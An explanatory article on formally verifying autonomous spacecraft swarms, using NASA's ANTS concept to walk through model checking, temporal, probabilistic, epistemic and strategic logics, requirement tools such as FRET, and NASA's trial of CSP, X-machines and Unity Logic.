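# Formal verification of autonomous multi-agent systems, with spacecraft swarms as the example

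## Spacecraft swarms and what it means to verify one formally

A spacecraft swarm is a group of small spacecraft that carry out a mission together by coordinating among themselves, with no member in charge. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely written property, such as "no two craft ever collide". Hardware and software companies have used it for decades on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Swarms are harder to verify, and since the early 2000s researchers at NASA and elsewhere have studied how far the same methods apply to them.

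Distance is the main reason to verify a swarm formally. In *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues estimate that a signal would take more than 40 minutes to travel to the regions such missions would visit and back, which is too long for ground control to deal with a hazard. Antenna time is also scarce. Universe Today's *Space Exploration Technologies* describes a later asteroid-swarm concept from Stanford and mentions that other missions already overload the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to reach distant craft. The swarm therefore has to act on its own, and Rouff and colleagues warn that errors may be neither observable nor correctable after launch. They recall that NASA may have lost the Mars Polar Lander because a single line of code was missing, and that investigators called space missions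 a "one strike and you are out" activity.

### The ANTS design

The best-studied example is ANTS, a concept from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. *ANTS (Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm)* (Curtis, Mica and colleagues, 2000) proposed sending about 1,000 spacecraft of roughly one kilogram each to survey the asteroid belt. Each craft would fly on a solar sail, a 100-square-metre reflective sheet pushed by sunlight, and would take about three and a half years to arrive.

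A one-kilogram craft has room for only one instrument, so the craft must specialise. About 80 per cent of them are workers, each with a single sensor such as a magnetometer or an X-ray spectrometer. Leaders, also called rulers in the papers, hold the mission's goals, choose the asteroids worth studying and coordinate the workers. Messengers carry data between the other craft and back to Earth. Curtis and colleagues allowed ten workers and two leaders or messengers for each asteroid. A swarm of 840 workers and 160 leaders and messengers could then study about 80 asteroids at a time, and perhaps 2,000 a year if each took two weeks and nothing went wrong.

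In an encounter, workers with cameras would track nearby asteroids and report new ones. A ruler that rates an asteroid as important announces it over a slow radio link, which carries about ten bits per second over 200,000 kilometres. Each worker compares the rulers' level of interest with its own ability to do its task, then heads for the asteroid or stays away. A messenger, faster than the rest, arrives first and serves as a relay. The workers then find their own orbits. Those with gamma-ray detectors fly low over the dark side, while those with X-ray spectrometers keep to the sunlit side. Curtis and colleagues left this choice to each craft so that the failure of one controller could not stop the survey. When a worker's memory is full, it transmits its data to a messenger at close range and moves on. These teams form around an asteroid and later break up. The later papers call them sub-swarms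 and place each one under a ruler.

The designers of ANTS expected to lose 60 to 70 per cent of the craft. In *Swarm-Based Space Exploration*, Hinchey, Sterritt and colleagues attribute these losses mostly to collisions with asteroids or other members of the swarm, because a craft with only a sail for thrust can hardly manoeuvre. This seems at odds with the original proposal, in which Curtis and colleagues thought the craft would have plenty of room to avoid one another. Anyone proving something about collisions in ANTS must first decide which account to model.

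A swarm that may lose two thirds of its craft must manage itself, and Rouff and colleagues list four properties it needs. It should be self-configuring, able to regroup its craft to examine many asteroids at once. It should be self-optimizing, with rulers learning to recognise promising asteroids and messengers finding better positions. It should be self-healing, able to recover from damage, for instance by promoting a worker to replace a lost ruler. Finally, it should be self-protecting, able to avoid asteroids and, during a solar storm, to change course or put its craft to sleep to save the sails. Learning makes the swarm harder to verify, because craft that leave Earth with identical software may behave differently by the time they reach their third asteroid.

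ANTS never flew. NASA's *PAM* page describes the Prospecting Asteroid Mission, which was to use the ANTS design, with ten sub-swarms of about 100 craft each and a time frame of 2020 to 2025. The page is marked as no longer maintained. Smaller swarms have flown since, but ANTS remains a useful test case because its designers documented so much of its intended behavior.

ANTS is also a slightly imperfect example of a swarm. An agent is anything that senses, decides and acts on its own, so each ANTS craft is one. Rouff and colleagues give the usual account, in which a swarm consists of many simple agents that interact locally, without a central controller or any member that sees the whole. ANTS does have rulers, though there are many of them. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) reserve "swarm" for robots that all behave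 alike and would call a group of specialists a "team". The field has no agreed definition, but the important feature for verification is that the group's behaviour depends on many local decisions and on messages that take time to arrive.

### Testing, simulation and proof

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. Engineers can't test a swarm in the asteroid belt beforehand, so they rely on simulation, in which a program imitates the craft and their surroundings. Advocates of proof sometimes underrate simulation. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study of a field robot in which 33 bugs turned up outdoors, and a crude simulation could reproduce all but one. But people had already seen those bugs. Each test or simulated run follows only one course of events, so even a thousand successful runs don't guarantee that the next will succeed.

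Formal verification starts from a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. The simplest kind of model is a set of states, such as "worker 12 is transmitting", and the transitions between them. A property is a statement about the model that is precise enough to be true or false. Most researchers write properties in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

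One way to find out whether the property holds is model checking, in which a program searches all the reachable states of the model and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who won the Turing Award for the method, report in their award lecture, *Model Checking*, that some engineers use it only for the counterexamples. Another way is theorem proving, which derives the property from the rules of the model by logical argument, with a computer checking each step. One proof can cover infinitely many states, but somebody has to find it, and in the early days a proof about a very short program could fill a paper of several pages.

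Runtime verification checks the property against what the system does while it is running. It covers only the current run, but that run includes the real hardware and environment. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) applies it to drones in 140 outdoor flights and reports that many newer verification methods have worked only in simulation or in indoor halls with precise position tracking.

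Most of the research uses model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers, of which 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification and 18 used theorem proving. Model checking doesn't require anyone to devise a clever proof, and it can find bugs as well as confirm their absence. Its weakness is that the search can become very large.

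### State explosion

A very simple model of an ANTS leader has only three states: communicating, reasoning and processing data. It leaves out nearly everything else, including the craft's position, its fuel and the content of its messages. Two such craft have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, because each state of the first can occur with each state of the second. Three craft have 27. In general, *n* craft with *m* states each have up to *m*ⁿ joint states, so 1,000 craft with three states each have up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. Adding one yes-or-no fact per craft, such as whether its sail is furled, raises the number to 6¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁷⁷⁸.

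By Clarke and colleagues' figures, a model checker that stores each state individually can handle about a million states, or 12 of these simplified leaders. From 1987 onwards, researchers learned to represent large sets of states by compact formulas, which let them handle more than 10²⁰ states, or about 42 leaders, and with later refinements more than 10¹²⁰, or about 250. Those larger figures come from systems whose state spaces are regular enough for compact formulas to describe, as is often true of circuits and protocols. The method can fail on far smaller systems that lack this regularity, and Clarke and colleagues note that in the worst case the explosion in the number of states is unavoidable.

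The obvious response is to simplify the model, but Rouff and colleagues complain that testers have traditionally done this by artificially cutting the number of states, which can hide errors. This can happen when the smaller model leaves out things the system can do. Abstraction is safer because it merges states so that the small model can do everything the large one can, and possibly more. If a property such as "no collision ever" holds on every run of the small model, Clarke and colleagues' theorem guarantees it for the large one too. However, abstraction can raise false alarms, because a counterexample in the small model may be a run that the real design could never produce. A person or program therefore has to check the counterexample and refine the model.

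### Errors that depend on timing

A race condition is an error that occurs only when events happen in a particular order or at particular moments. One can arise during self-healing. Suppose a ruler has failed, and two workers, A and B, follow the same rule. Each waits for a set time after the ruler's last message, then announces a takeover and becomes the ruler unless another craft has already announced one. If A's announcement reaches B before B's wait ends, B remains a worker. If B's wait ends while A's announcement is still on its way, B announces a takeover too. The team then has two rulers, each sending orders to the same workers, even though both craft followed the rule.

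Testing could easily miss this fault. An announcement of 100 bits takes ten seconds over the ten-bit-per-second link of the ANTS proposal. If the two waits end at random moments within the same hour, the chance that they end within ten seconds of each other is about 1 in 180. A hundred simulated takeovers would therefore have a 57 per cent chance of showing no fault. Yet ANTS was expected to lose about a hundred of its 160 rulers and messengers, and over a hundred real takeovers the chance of at least one double ruler is 43 per cent. A model checker doesn't depend on chance here, because it tries both orders. Its counterexample would have four steps: the ruler fails, A announces, B announces, and both messages arrive.

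The problem grows quickly with the number of messages, since ten messages in transit can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues add in *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems* that engineers may struggle to recreate such an error after it occurs, because it depends on exact data and timing.

Model checkers find errors of this kind in working software. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a payment system in which staff could cancel a payment while the charge request was still in transit. The system then confirmed the cancellation even though the charge had gone through. The model checker predicted the fault, and the researchers reproduced it by running the unmodified code against an emulator of the payment provider. *Specula* (2026), a tool that automates the modelling, found 249 bugs in 48 software projects, most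 of them in code where many processes run at once. Model checking exposed 200 of the bugs, and for 187 of those it also found the shortest run that leads to the failure.

### Behaviour that belongs to the whole

Some of a swarm's behaviour is hard to see in the rules of any one member, and researchers call this emergence. Starlings, for example, follow their neighbours, and the flock forms shapes that no bird planned. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) contrasts the flock with a clock, whose parts also interact but in a way that anyone who opens the case can follow. The paper argues that whether something counts as emergent depends partly on what the observer knows. It finds no consensus on a formal definition, although verification researchers have proposed one that a computer can check.

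Designers want emergence because it lets simple craft do complicated work, but failures can also emerge. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a study by Winfield and Nembrini of robots that move as a group by keeping in contact with one another. The group coped when a robot failed completely, but when only a robot's wheels failed and the rest of it kept working, the others stayed with it and it anchored the whole swarm in place. An engineer who checked each robot separately could easily miss this kind of failure.

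Rouff and colleagues argue that a swarm may be capable of an unwanted behaviour that doesn't appear in any simulation anyone runs. They therefore reject the view of some researchers that formal analysis of emergent systems is hopeless and that simulation is the only way to learn what a swarm will do. Their argument doesn't show that proof will succeed, and they concede that formal methods had done very little with emergence when they wrote.

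### From the model to the machine

A proof about a model covers every run that the model allows, which testing cannot do. Whether the proof holds for the real machine depends on how accurate the model is. If someone modelling the takeover rule assumed that messages arrive instantly, a model checker would correctly confirm that the model never has two rulers, but the real craft would still have the fault. Luckcuck and colleagues call this mismatch the "reality gap" and consider it especially serious for robots, whose surroundings are hard to describe and change as the robots move. Sifakis similarly said in his part of the Turing lecture that engineers could derive exact models of circuits but did not know how to build equally faithful models of hardware and software together.

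The property being proved can also be wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a mismatch between the model and the world, and argues that in general no proof can certify that either gap is closed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from encryption software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake, which was found by ordinary tests with known answers.

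Proofs about software also depend on the hardware. The proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, extend down to its binary code, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that they assume the processor works as specified. It also warns that the guarantees no longer hold if a cosmic ray changes the memory. That is unlikely to affect a desktop computer, but the ANTS designers expected solar storms to damage their spacecraft's electronics.

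*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems of networked computers that had machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite searching them for more than eight months. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to everything else. This is good evidence that proof works, and a warning about the parts of a system outside the proof. A spacecraft has more of these than a server, because its sail, sensors and radio all lie outside the program.

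Runtime verification can check some of a model's assumptions during operation. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work by Mitsch and others, who proved that a ground robot avoids obstacles and then used the same model to generate monitors that check whether the world still matches the model. In the asteroid belt, such a monitor would need a safe manoeuvre it could trigger without help from Earth, since advice would arrive 40 minutes late.

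## The properties a swarm is checked for

Engineers usually write requirements in English, but a model checker takes a formula as input, and most of the work of translating is deciding what the English means. For the requirement that no two craft ever collide, somebody first has to define "collide" as a condition that is either true or false at each moment, and more than one definition is possible. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on grasping spent rocket stages in space, where the requirement became that the vehicle and its target must never have the same position. That would be too weak for ANTS, where each craft carries a 100-square-metre sail. If the sails are square, two of them can touch at the corners while the centres of the craft are still 14 metres apart. It is safer to define collide(i, j) as true when the centres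 of craft i and craft j are less than 15 metres apart.

The formula is then short:

G ¬collide(i, j)

In words: "at every moment from now on, craft i and craft j are not colliding." G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". The swarm needs one such formula for each pair of craft, which makes 499,500 formulas for 1,000 craft. Researchers call this a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to expose a violation, because the run can stop at the collision. (Checking craft that move continuously, and not in steps, takes other methods, which a later section covers.)

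### Lost leaders and possible futures

A liveness property means that something good eventually happens. ANTS needs one for self-healing:

G (lost(r) → F replaced(r))

The formula means that at every moment, if ruler r is lost, a replacement is in place at that moment or a later one. F stands for "eventually" and the arrow for "if ... then". Only an endless run can violate this formula, so a model checker reports a violation as a few steps followed by a loop that could repeat forever. A monitor on board could never report a violation, because the replacement might still come later. Engineers therefore often prefer a deadline, such as "within 48 hours", which turns the requirement into a safety property that a monitor can check.

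The formula also holds in some runs that nobody wants, such as the race condition described earlier, in which two workers both took over from the same ruler. Another formula, G ¬(ruler(A) ∧ ruler(B)), rules this out by requiring that A and B are never both rulers. The liveness formula can also fail for reasons no designer could prevent, for example if the radio link never works again. Modellers therefore tend to prove it under an assumption such as G F linked, which means that the link keeps coming back however often it fails.

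All of these formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one run at a time. A design passes if every run satisfies the formula. Branching temporal logic, of which CTL is the standard version, can also describe the alternatives open at each point, using A for "in every future" and E for "in some future":

AG EF asleep(w)

This property holds if, from every state the swarm can reach, at least one possible future leads to worker w being asleep. It would matter before a solar storm, when a worker that has reached a state from which it can't shut down would be at risk. LTL can't express the property because it evaluates each run separately, and a single run doesn't show what else could have happened.

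The time to check a CTL formula is at worst proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. For LTL, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but people rarely write long ones. State explosion is a much bigger problem for both logics than the length of the formula.

### Probability and deadlines

The ANTS designers expected to lose most of their craft, so a requirement that allows no failures at all would rule out the whole mission. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) lets an engineer ask for a result with a stated probability and by a stated time. Suppose the model advances in steps of one hour, and the swarm has two weeks, or 336 hours, to map an asteroid, as in the ANTS proposal:

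P≥1 (G (chosen(a) → P≥0.99 (F≤336 mapped(a))))

The property holds if it is certain that, whenever a ruler chooses asteroid a, the swarm has at least a 0.99 probability of mapping it within 336 hours.

Where the 0.99 appears in a requirement matters a good deal. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, considered putting the probability in front of the whole requirement and decided against it, partly because a design could then pass just because the condition rarely arises. If a dangerous solar storm strikes in only one mission out of 200, a swarm that never protects itself still satisfies "with probability at least 0.99, whenever a storm comes, the craft furl their sails in time". When the condition is common, a design can fail even though it handles each event with probability 0.99. At 2,000 asteroids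 a year, a swarm that maps each one with that probability would miss about 20. If the misses are independent, its chance of missing none in a year is about two in a billion, so it would fail the requirement "with probability at least 0.99, every asteroid that year is mapped".

A probabilistic model checker, such as the widely used PRISM, calculates these probabilities from a Markov chain, a model in which every transition has a probability. The calculation takes more work than a search, but finding the transition probabilities is harder still. As a very crude example, suppose the swarm has the same chance of finishing the map in each hour. If that chance is 1.4 per cent, the probability of finishing within 336 hours is 0.991 and the requirement holds. If it is 1.3 per cent, the probability is 0.988 and the requirement fails. Nobody could estimate this chance for the asteroid belt to a tenth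 of a percentage point before going there, so a result this close to the threshold would be of little use.

### What a craft knows

A worker with a full memory has to erase old data, and it should do so only when the data are safe. It isn't enough for the ruler to have received them, because the worker may be unaware of that. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, adds an operator K for this purpose:

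G (erase(w) → K_w has(r))

In words: "at every moment, if worker w erases its data, then w knows that ruler r has them."

Here, worker w "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every state that w can't distinguish from the actual one. Suppose w has sent its data to the ruler through a messenger and heard nothing since. In one possible state the data arrived, and in another the messenger hit an asteroid on the way. Both states look the same to w, so w doesn't know that the ruler has the data, even if the ruler does. An acknowledgement from the ruler rules out the second state, provided the ruler sends one only after the data arrive.

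But the ruler doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. It could ask the worker to acknowledge that message too, but then the worker wouldn't know whether its reply arrived. Over a link that can lose messages, no finite number of acknowledgements removes this uncertainty. A design therefore can't work if it needs two craft to be sure of each other in this unlimited sense before they act. Trying to write the requirement as a formula is a good way to discover this problem.

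Checking properties about what a craft knows takes little extra computation if that knowledge depends only on what its memory currently holds, because the checker only has to group the states that look alike to the craft. If each craft can remember everything it has ever observed, the worst-case difficulty grows by roughly another exponential for each layer of "A knows that B knows". Luckcuck and colleagues found three papers that used MCMAS, a model checker built for such properties. Two of its users, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, checked how many faulty robots a swarm could contain before its properties failed.

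### What a team can guarantee

The formula EF mapped(a) is true if the swarm could map the asteroid with enough luck. AF mapped(a) is true only if it will map the asteroid whatever anyone does, including its own craft. Designers often want something in between, namely that the craft can choose their actions so as to succeed whatever else happens. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this by naming a team:

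⟨⟨team⟩⟩ F mapped(a)

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the property that a team has a strategy ensuring it eventually maps asteroid a, whatever the other agents do. The environment counts as one of the other agents, and a modeller has to limit what it can do. If it can put a rock in front of every craft at any moment, no team can guarantee that it will map the asteroid. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) weakens the requirement to a strategy that succeeds with at least a given probability. PCTL is the special case in which the team is empty and no agent has a choice of actions.

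No craft in a swarm can observe the whole state of the swarm. If every craft could, checking an ATL property would take about as much computation as checking a CTL property, because the checker could work backwards from the goal and pick the best action in each state separately.

If a worker stops hearing from its ruler, either the ruler has failed and the worker should take over, or the ruler's antenna is pointing the wrong way and the worker should wait. Each state has a winning action, but the worker can't tell the states apart, so it has to do the same thing in both. The checker therefore has to evaluate whole strategies. A worker that can distinguish 30 situations and has two actions in each has 2³⁰ strategies, or about a billion, even if it ignores the past. Ten such workers have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint strategies.

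*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk et al., 2025) summarises how hard it is to check ATL properties when agents see only part of the state. If the agents have no memory, the problem ranges from Δ₂ᴾ-complete to PSPACE-complete, depending on the variant of the logic, and all known algorithms for these variants can take exponential time. If the agents remember everything they have observed, the problem ranges from EXPTIME-complete, where exponential time is provably unavoidable in the worst case, to undecidable, where no algorithm can give the right answer every time.

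"Has a strategy" can also be read in two ways, both defined by Kurpiewski and colleagues. On the objective reading, the strategy only has to work from the actual state. If the silent ruler is dead, the worker can succeed by taking over, even though it cannot know that the ruler is dead. On the subjective reading, the strategy must work from every state the worker considers possible, and in this case the worker has no such strategy. The subjective reading seems right for spacecraft software, which has to act on what it can detect.

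### A rocket checked in probabilistic ATL

Kurpiewski and colleagues applied PATL to Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket from the Polish company SpaceForest, built to carry experiments to an altitude of 150 kilometres and back. Only one agent appears in their formulas, the rocket itself, and it has two possible actions: keep the engine running or disengage it. Weather enters through the transition probabilities, which the team estimated by counting how often each transition occurred in test flights and simulated ones. A state is "good" if the rocket is close enough to its reference trajectory, for example within about 500 metres. The three formulas were:

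- ⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩≥p F (Good ∧ Finish): the rocket can finish in a good state with probability at least p.
- ⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩≥p G (Disengaged → Good): it can ensure, with probability at least p, that it is in a good state whenever its engine is disengaged.
- ⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩≥p G (Finish → (Good ∨ Disengaged)): it can ensure, with probability at least p, that it finishes either in a good state or with its engine disengaged.

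The team tried p at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, and time steps from 1 second down to 0.1 seconds. In one probabilistic model the rocket has access to its exact state, and in the other only to sensor readings rounded to whole numbers. The table gives the highest of the three p values that the checker confirmed.

| Property | Exact state | Rounded readings |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in a good state | 0.5 with 1 s steps; 0.25 with 0.5 s and 0.2 s; no answer with 0.1 s | 0.25; no answer with 0.1 s |
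| Good whenever disengaged | 0.5 with 1 s and 0.2 s steps; 0.25 with 0.5 s and 0.1 s | 0.25 |
| Finish good or disengaged | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With rounded readings, no property held at 0.9, which is useful to know because a real rocket also has imperfect sensors. The middle row is more worrying for the method. At p = 0.5 with the exact state, the answer changes from true to false, back to true, and then to false again as the time steps get finer. The answer depends on how the modellers divided up time, so it can't yet count as a fact about the rocket.

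The team also built a model without probabilities, in which all three formulas held at every step size. This is odd, because a strategy that works against every possible outcome should still work, with probability 1, once the outcomes have probabilities. The models must differ in some other way, perhaps because the one without probabilities in effect lets the rocket choose among the outcomes. The fact that the formulas held in that model is therefore weak evidence of safety.

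Checking time rises steeply with the number of states. Checking the first property at p = 0.9 with rounded readings took 9 seconds for 1,102 states and 35 minutes for 5,602. At 11,210 states, the checker had not finished after four hours. Nine of the three-state ANTS leaders from the previous section would have more joint states than that. A swarm would also have multiple agents that each see something different, which this study did not include.

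### Writing requirements in structured English

Few engineers can write these formulas reliably, and specialists make mistakes too. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish and automatically translates them into formulas. A FRETish sentence has fixed slots for the mode of operation, the condition, the component, the probability, the timing and the required response. The asteroid requirement would read "whenever asteroid_chosen Swarm shall with probability >= 0.99 within 336 ticks satisfy asteroid_mapped". Mavridou and colleagues added the probability slot and tested it on 391 requirements from published work and an aircraft project, of which FRET could express 334.

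A requirement in restricted English can still mean something its writer did not intend. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so "Craft shall satisfy !collision" means only that the craft will at some point not be colliding. If the sail must stay furled for 48 hours "upon" a solar storm, the 48 hours run from the start of the storm, so the sail could unfurl during a three-day storm. With "whenever", the 48 hours restart at each hour of the storm, so the sail stays furled until two days after the storm ends. FRET helps writers catch such mistakes by explaining each sentence in words and diagrams and providing a simulator. Automatic tests by Mavridou and colleagues also found an error in the formulas for requirements tied to a mode of operation, which they note a person reading the formulas could easily have missed.

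FRET can also look for conflicts between requirements. For example, one requirement might be that a worker furls its sail immediately in a storm, and another that it steers away immediately from a nearby asteroid. If a storm and an asteroid arrive together, a worker whose only thrust comes from its sail can't do both, so no program could satisfy both requirements. Engineers can also turn the formulas into runtime monitors, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes for robots. In the rocket-stage project, Farrell and colleagues wrote monitors by hand from the FRET requirements, and the monitors exposed errors in the requirements.

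Much of the benefit of formalising requirements comes before any checking. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), engineers who used FRET on an aircraft engine controller found it useful "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning". They started with 14 requirements in English and ended with 42 in FRETish.

FRET can't supply a number that the English leaves out. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of 0.9. An expert chose these values from experience with laboratory dressing experiments, but nobody has comparable experience of flying a swarm through the asteroid belt. Translation can also lose meaning. A requirement to listen for the user's voice and a requirement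 to stop talking when the user speaks became the same formula.

FRETish's most awkward gap for swarms is that it has no way to write "for every craft" or "for any two craft". Farrell and colleagues worked around this with extra variables and naming conventions, which is manageable for one engine's sensors but impractical for 499,500 pairs of craft. FRET also can't express a time window that starts later than now, such as "between 10 and 20 hours from now". Its output is temporal logic, with or without probabilities, so it has no operators for knowledge or strategy.

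### Requirements that resist a formula

Some of ANTS's goals, most clearly "do good science", have no obvious formula in any of these logics. To check that goal, someone has to replace it with something countable, perhaps "each month, map at least 100 asteroids with at least five kinds of instrument". A swarm could meet that target by choosing 100 easy, dull asteroids next to one another. The proof that it met the target would be sound, but scientists would still have to judge whether the target was a good substitute for good science.

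Goals that change in flight pose a different difficulty, because the formula must be written before launch, while the rulers are supposed to learn during the mission which asteroids are worth a visit. Engineers can partly handle this by making the goal a variable. For each goal g on a list, they can require that whenever a ruler adopts g, the swarm achieves it or drops it within a set time. This covers the listed goals in any order, but not a goal that nobody thought to list. It also doesn't check whether the ruler was right to change goals.

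"Self-optimizing" may be hard to define precisely. If it means that, from some point on, messages always take less than an hour, the formula is F G fast, where "fast" means under an hour. But the designers wanted messengers to find better positions, and "better" compares the actual run with another run that could have happened instead. An LTL formula describes one run at a time, and CTL can't compare two runs step by step either. Engineers can set a fixed benchmark, but they would then be specifying a minimum standard rather than optimization.

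Luckcuck and colleagues describe RELAX, a language intended for such cases, in which developers mark the requirements that a system may loosen while it runs. Its semantics are based on fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. This suits a swarm that has to give up some mapping to survive a storm. Someone still has to decide in advance which requirements may be loosened, and collision avoidance presumably shouldn't be one of them.

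### What researchers have checked

By 2018, researchers most often used temporal logic to state the properties they checked. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 156 papers on robots, of which 63 fell within the scope of their survey. Of those 63, 27 used some form of temporal logic, including probabilistic and epistemic forms, and no other kind of logic appeared in more than three. Model checking appeared in 32 papers, and theorem proving and runtime monitoring in three each.

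The larger 2025 survey by Azaiez and colleagues shows much the same preference, with ordinary temporal logic in 90 of its 181 papers and probabilistic temporal logic in another 21. They did not count logics of knowledge separately, so any papers that used them must be among the 17 under "other logics". Seventeen per cent of the papers combined several methods, against 13 per cent in the earlier survey, but this is only a hint of a trend because the two surveys used different search methods. Azaiez and colleagues have yet to publish their figures for multi-agent systems.

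A swarm would probably need a combination of verification tools. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) argue in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that each tool suits only certain kinds of property, and that it isn't clear how to connect proofs about single robots with proofs about the group.

| Property | Logic | Technique able to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No two craft ever collide | LTL or CTL | Model checking if space and time come in steps; theorem proving for continuous motion; monitors during flight |
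| Another craft eventually takes over from a lost ruler | LTL | Model checking or theorem proving; monitors only if there is a deadline |
| A worker can always still reach sleep mode | CTL | Model checking |
| The swarm maps an asteroid within T with probability at least 0.99 | PCTL | Probabilistic model checking, for example with PRISM |
| A worker knows its ruler has its data | Temporal logic with K | Model checking with a multi-agent tool such as MCMAS |
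| A team can guarantee a result | ATL, or PATL with probabilities | Strategic model checking, so far on small models when craft see only part of the state |
| "Good science", "self-optimizing" | None until someone chooses a measure | Depends on the measure; people have to judge whether it is a good one |

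## NASA's trial of four formal notations on the ANTS design

A model checker needs both a model and a formula, so someone has to describe the swarm in a notation with an exact meaning. In the mid-2000s, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the contractor SAIC ran a project called Formal Approaches to Swarm Technologies (FAST) to find out which notation would suit a mission like ANTS. The team wanted to predict how 1,000 spacecraft would behave, both individually and as a swarm.

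### Choosing the notations

The team compared existing notations on five criteria. A notation should be able to describe many processes running at once under real-time limits, and the algorithms inside each craft. It should also have a mathematical basis, working software tools and, preferably, a record of use on agents or swarms.

Few of the candidate notations could handle both concurrent processes and algorithms. In the comparison by Rouff and colleagues, the notation CSP handles concurrent processes but not algorithms, and Z, which is based on set theory, does the reverse. Six of the eight hybrids they looked at handled both, but none of those six had tools.

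The need to analyse emergent behaviour narrowed the choice further. The team found only two approaches that had been used to do this for swarms: WSCCS, with which Tofts had modelled social insects, and artificial physics, which steers craft by imaginary forces. *A Survey of Formal Methods for Intelligent Swarms* (Rouff, Truszkowski and colleagues, 2004) calls artificial physics very promising, but the team left it out because it was new and because someone would have to translate between the forces and the software. They also left out cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, because they had no built-in way to analyse emergence.

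The NASA team chose CSP, WSCCS, X-machines and Unity Logic. The team already knew CSP from specifying LOGOS, an earlier multi-agent system at Goddard, and used it as the baseline. X-machines had already been used in cell biology. Unity Logic looks more like classical logic than the others do, and the team included it for contrast. Most of the published fragments describe an ANTS leader (or ruler) in its three working states: communicating, reasoning and processing data.

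### Messages in CSP

Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1978, is a process algebra, a notation with algebraic laws for processes that run at once and exchange messages. At the top level, the whole of ANTS takes one line:

ANTS = Leader(i) ∥ Messenger(j) ∥ Worker(k)

The sign ∥ means "runs at the same time as", and i, j and k number the craft of each type. Each leader consists in turn of two processes, one that handles its messages and one that maintains its goals and its model of the surroundings. When another leader sends news, the first of these does the following (slightly simplified):

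LEADER_INFORMATION = model ! msg → goals ! msg → LEADER_COM

This expression means "send the message to the part that keeps the model, then to the part that keeps the goals, then go back to listening." The exclamation mark means "send" and the arrow means "then".

In CSP, a sender waits until the receiver takes the message. If two leaders send each other a request at the same moment, each waits forever for the other to receive it, which is a deadlock. CSP is good at exposing deadlocks because it has rules for working out every sequence of events a specification allows. An engineer can then prove that the specification allows no bad sequence, such as one that ends in a deadlock. Rouff and colleagues judged CSP very good for describing protocols and finding race conditions, but found no facility in it for evaluating emergent behaviour.

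Plain CSP models radio poorly, because the sender waits for the receiver and a message arrives the moment it leaves. The model therefore omits the delay that produced two rulers in the takeover example. A modeller can restore it by adding a process for the radio link, which takes a message from one craft and delivers it to another later. The FAST team also noted that some variants of CSP allow delayed and queued messages.

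One of the team's assumptions would have been a good test case for a model checker. If a message fits none of the expected types, the leader returns it to the sender marked as an error. In their 2012 chapter *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, Hinchey, Rash and colleagues assume that some mechanism keeps an error message from coming back as another error. Without it, two spacecraft could return the same message to each other forever. CSP can be used to prove that a design has no endless loops of this kind. The team stressed that a CSP specification is easy to convert into input for a model checker, but the FAST papers don't report running one on ANTS.

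### Simple logic and a memory for goals

Unity Logic comes from a 1988 book on parallel programs by Chandy and Misra. A typical line from the ANTS specification is:

[Communicating] ReasoningDeliberative(Leader) [Reasoning]

It means that if a communicating leader reasons deliberately, it is in the reasoning state. Further statements can be derived from such lines by ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Rouff and colleagues thought this might suit the program that does a leader's reasoning. They found it too simple for abstract matters such as mission goals, and it cannot express why a leader would choose one action over another.

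An X-machine is a state machine with a memory. The leader's memory m has two parts, the mission's goals and the leader's model of its surroundings. Each step is a function that takes the memory and an input, and gives an output and a new memory:

φ(m, Worker) = (m′, SentMessageWorker)

In the X-machine model, the input "Worker" makes the leader send a message to a worker and changes the leader's memory from m to m′. The NASA team considered X-machines highly effective for tracking goals and models as they change, but found them little help in predicting what several agents would do together.

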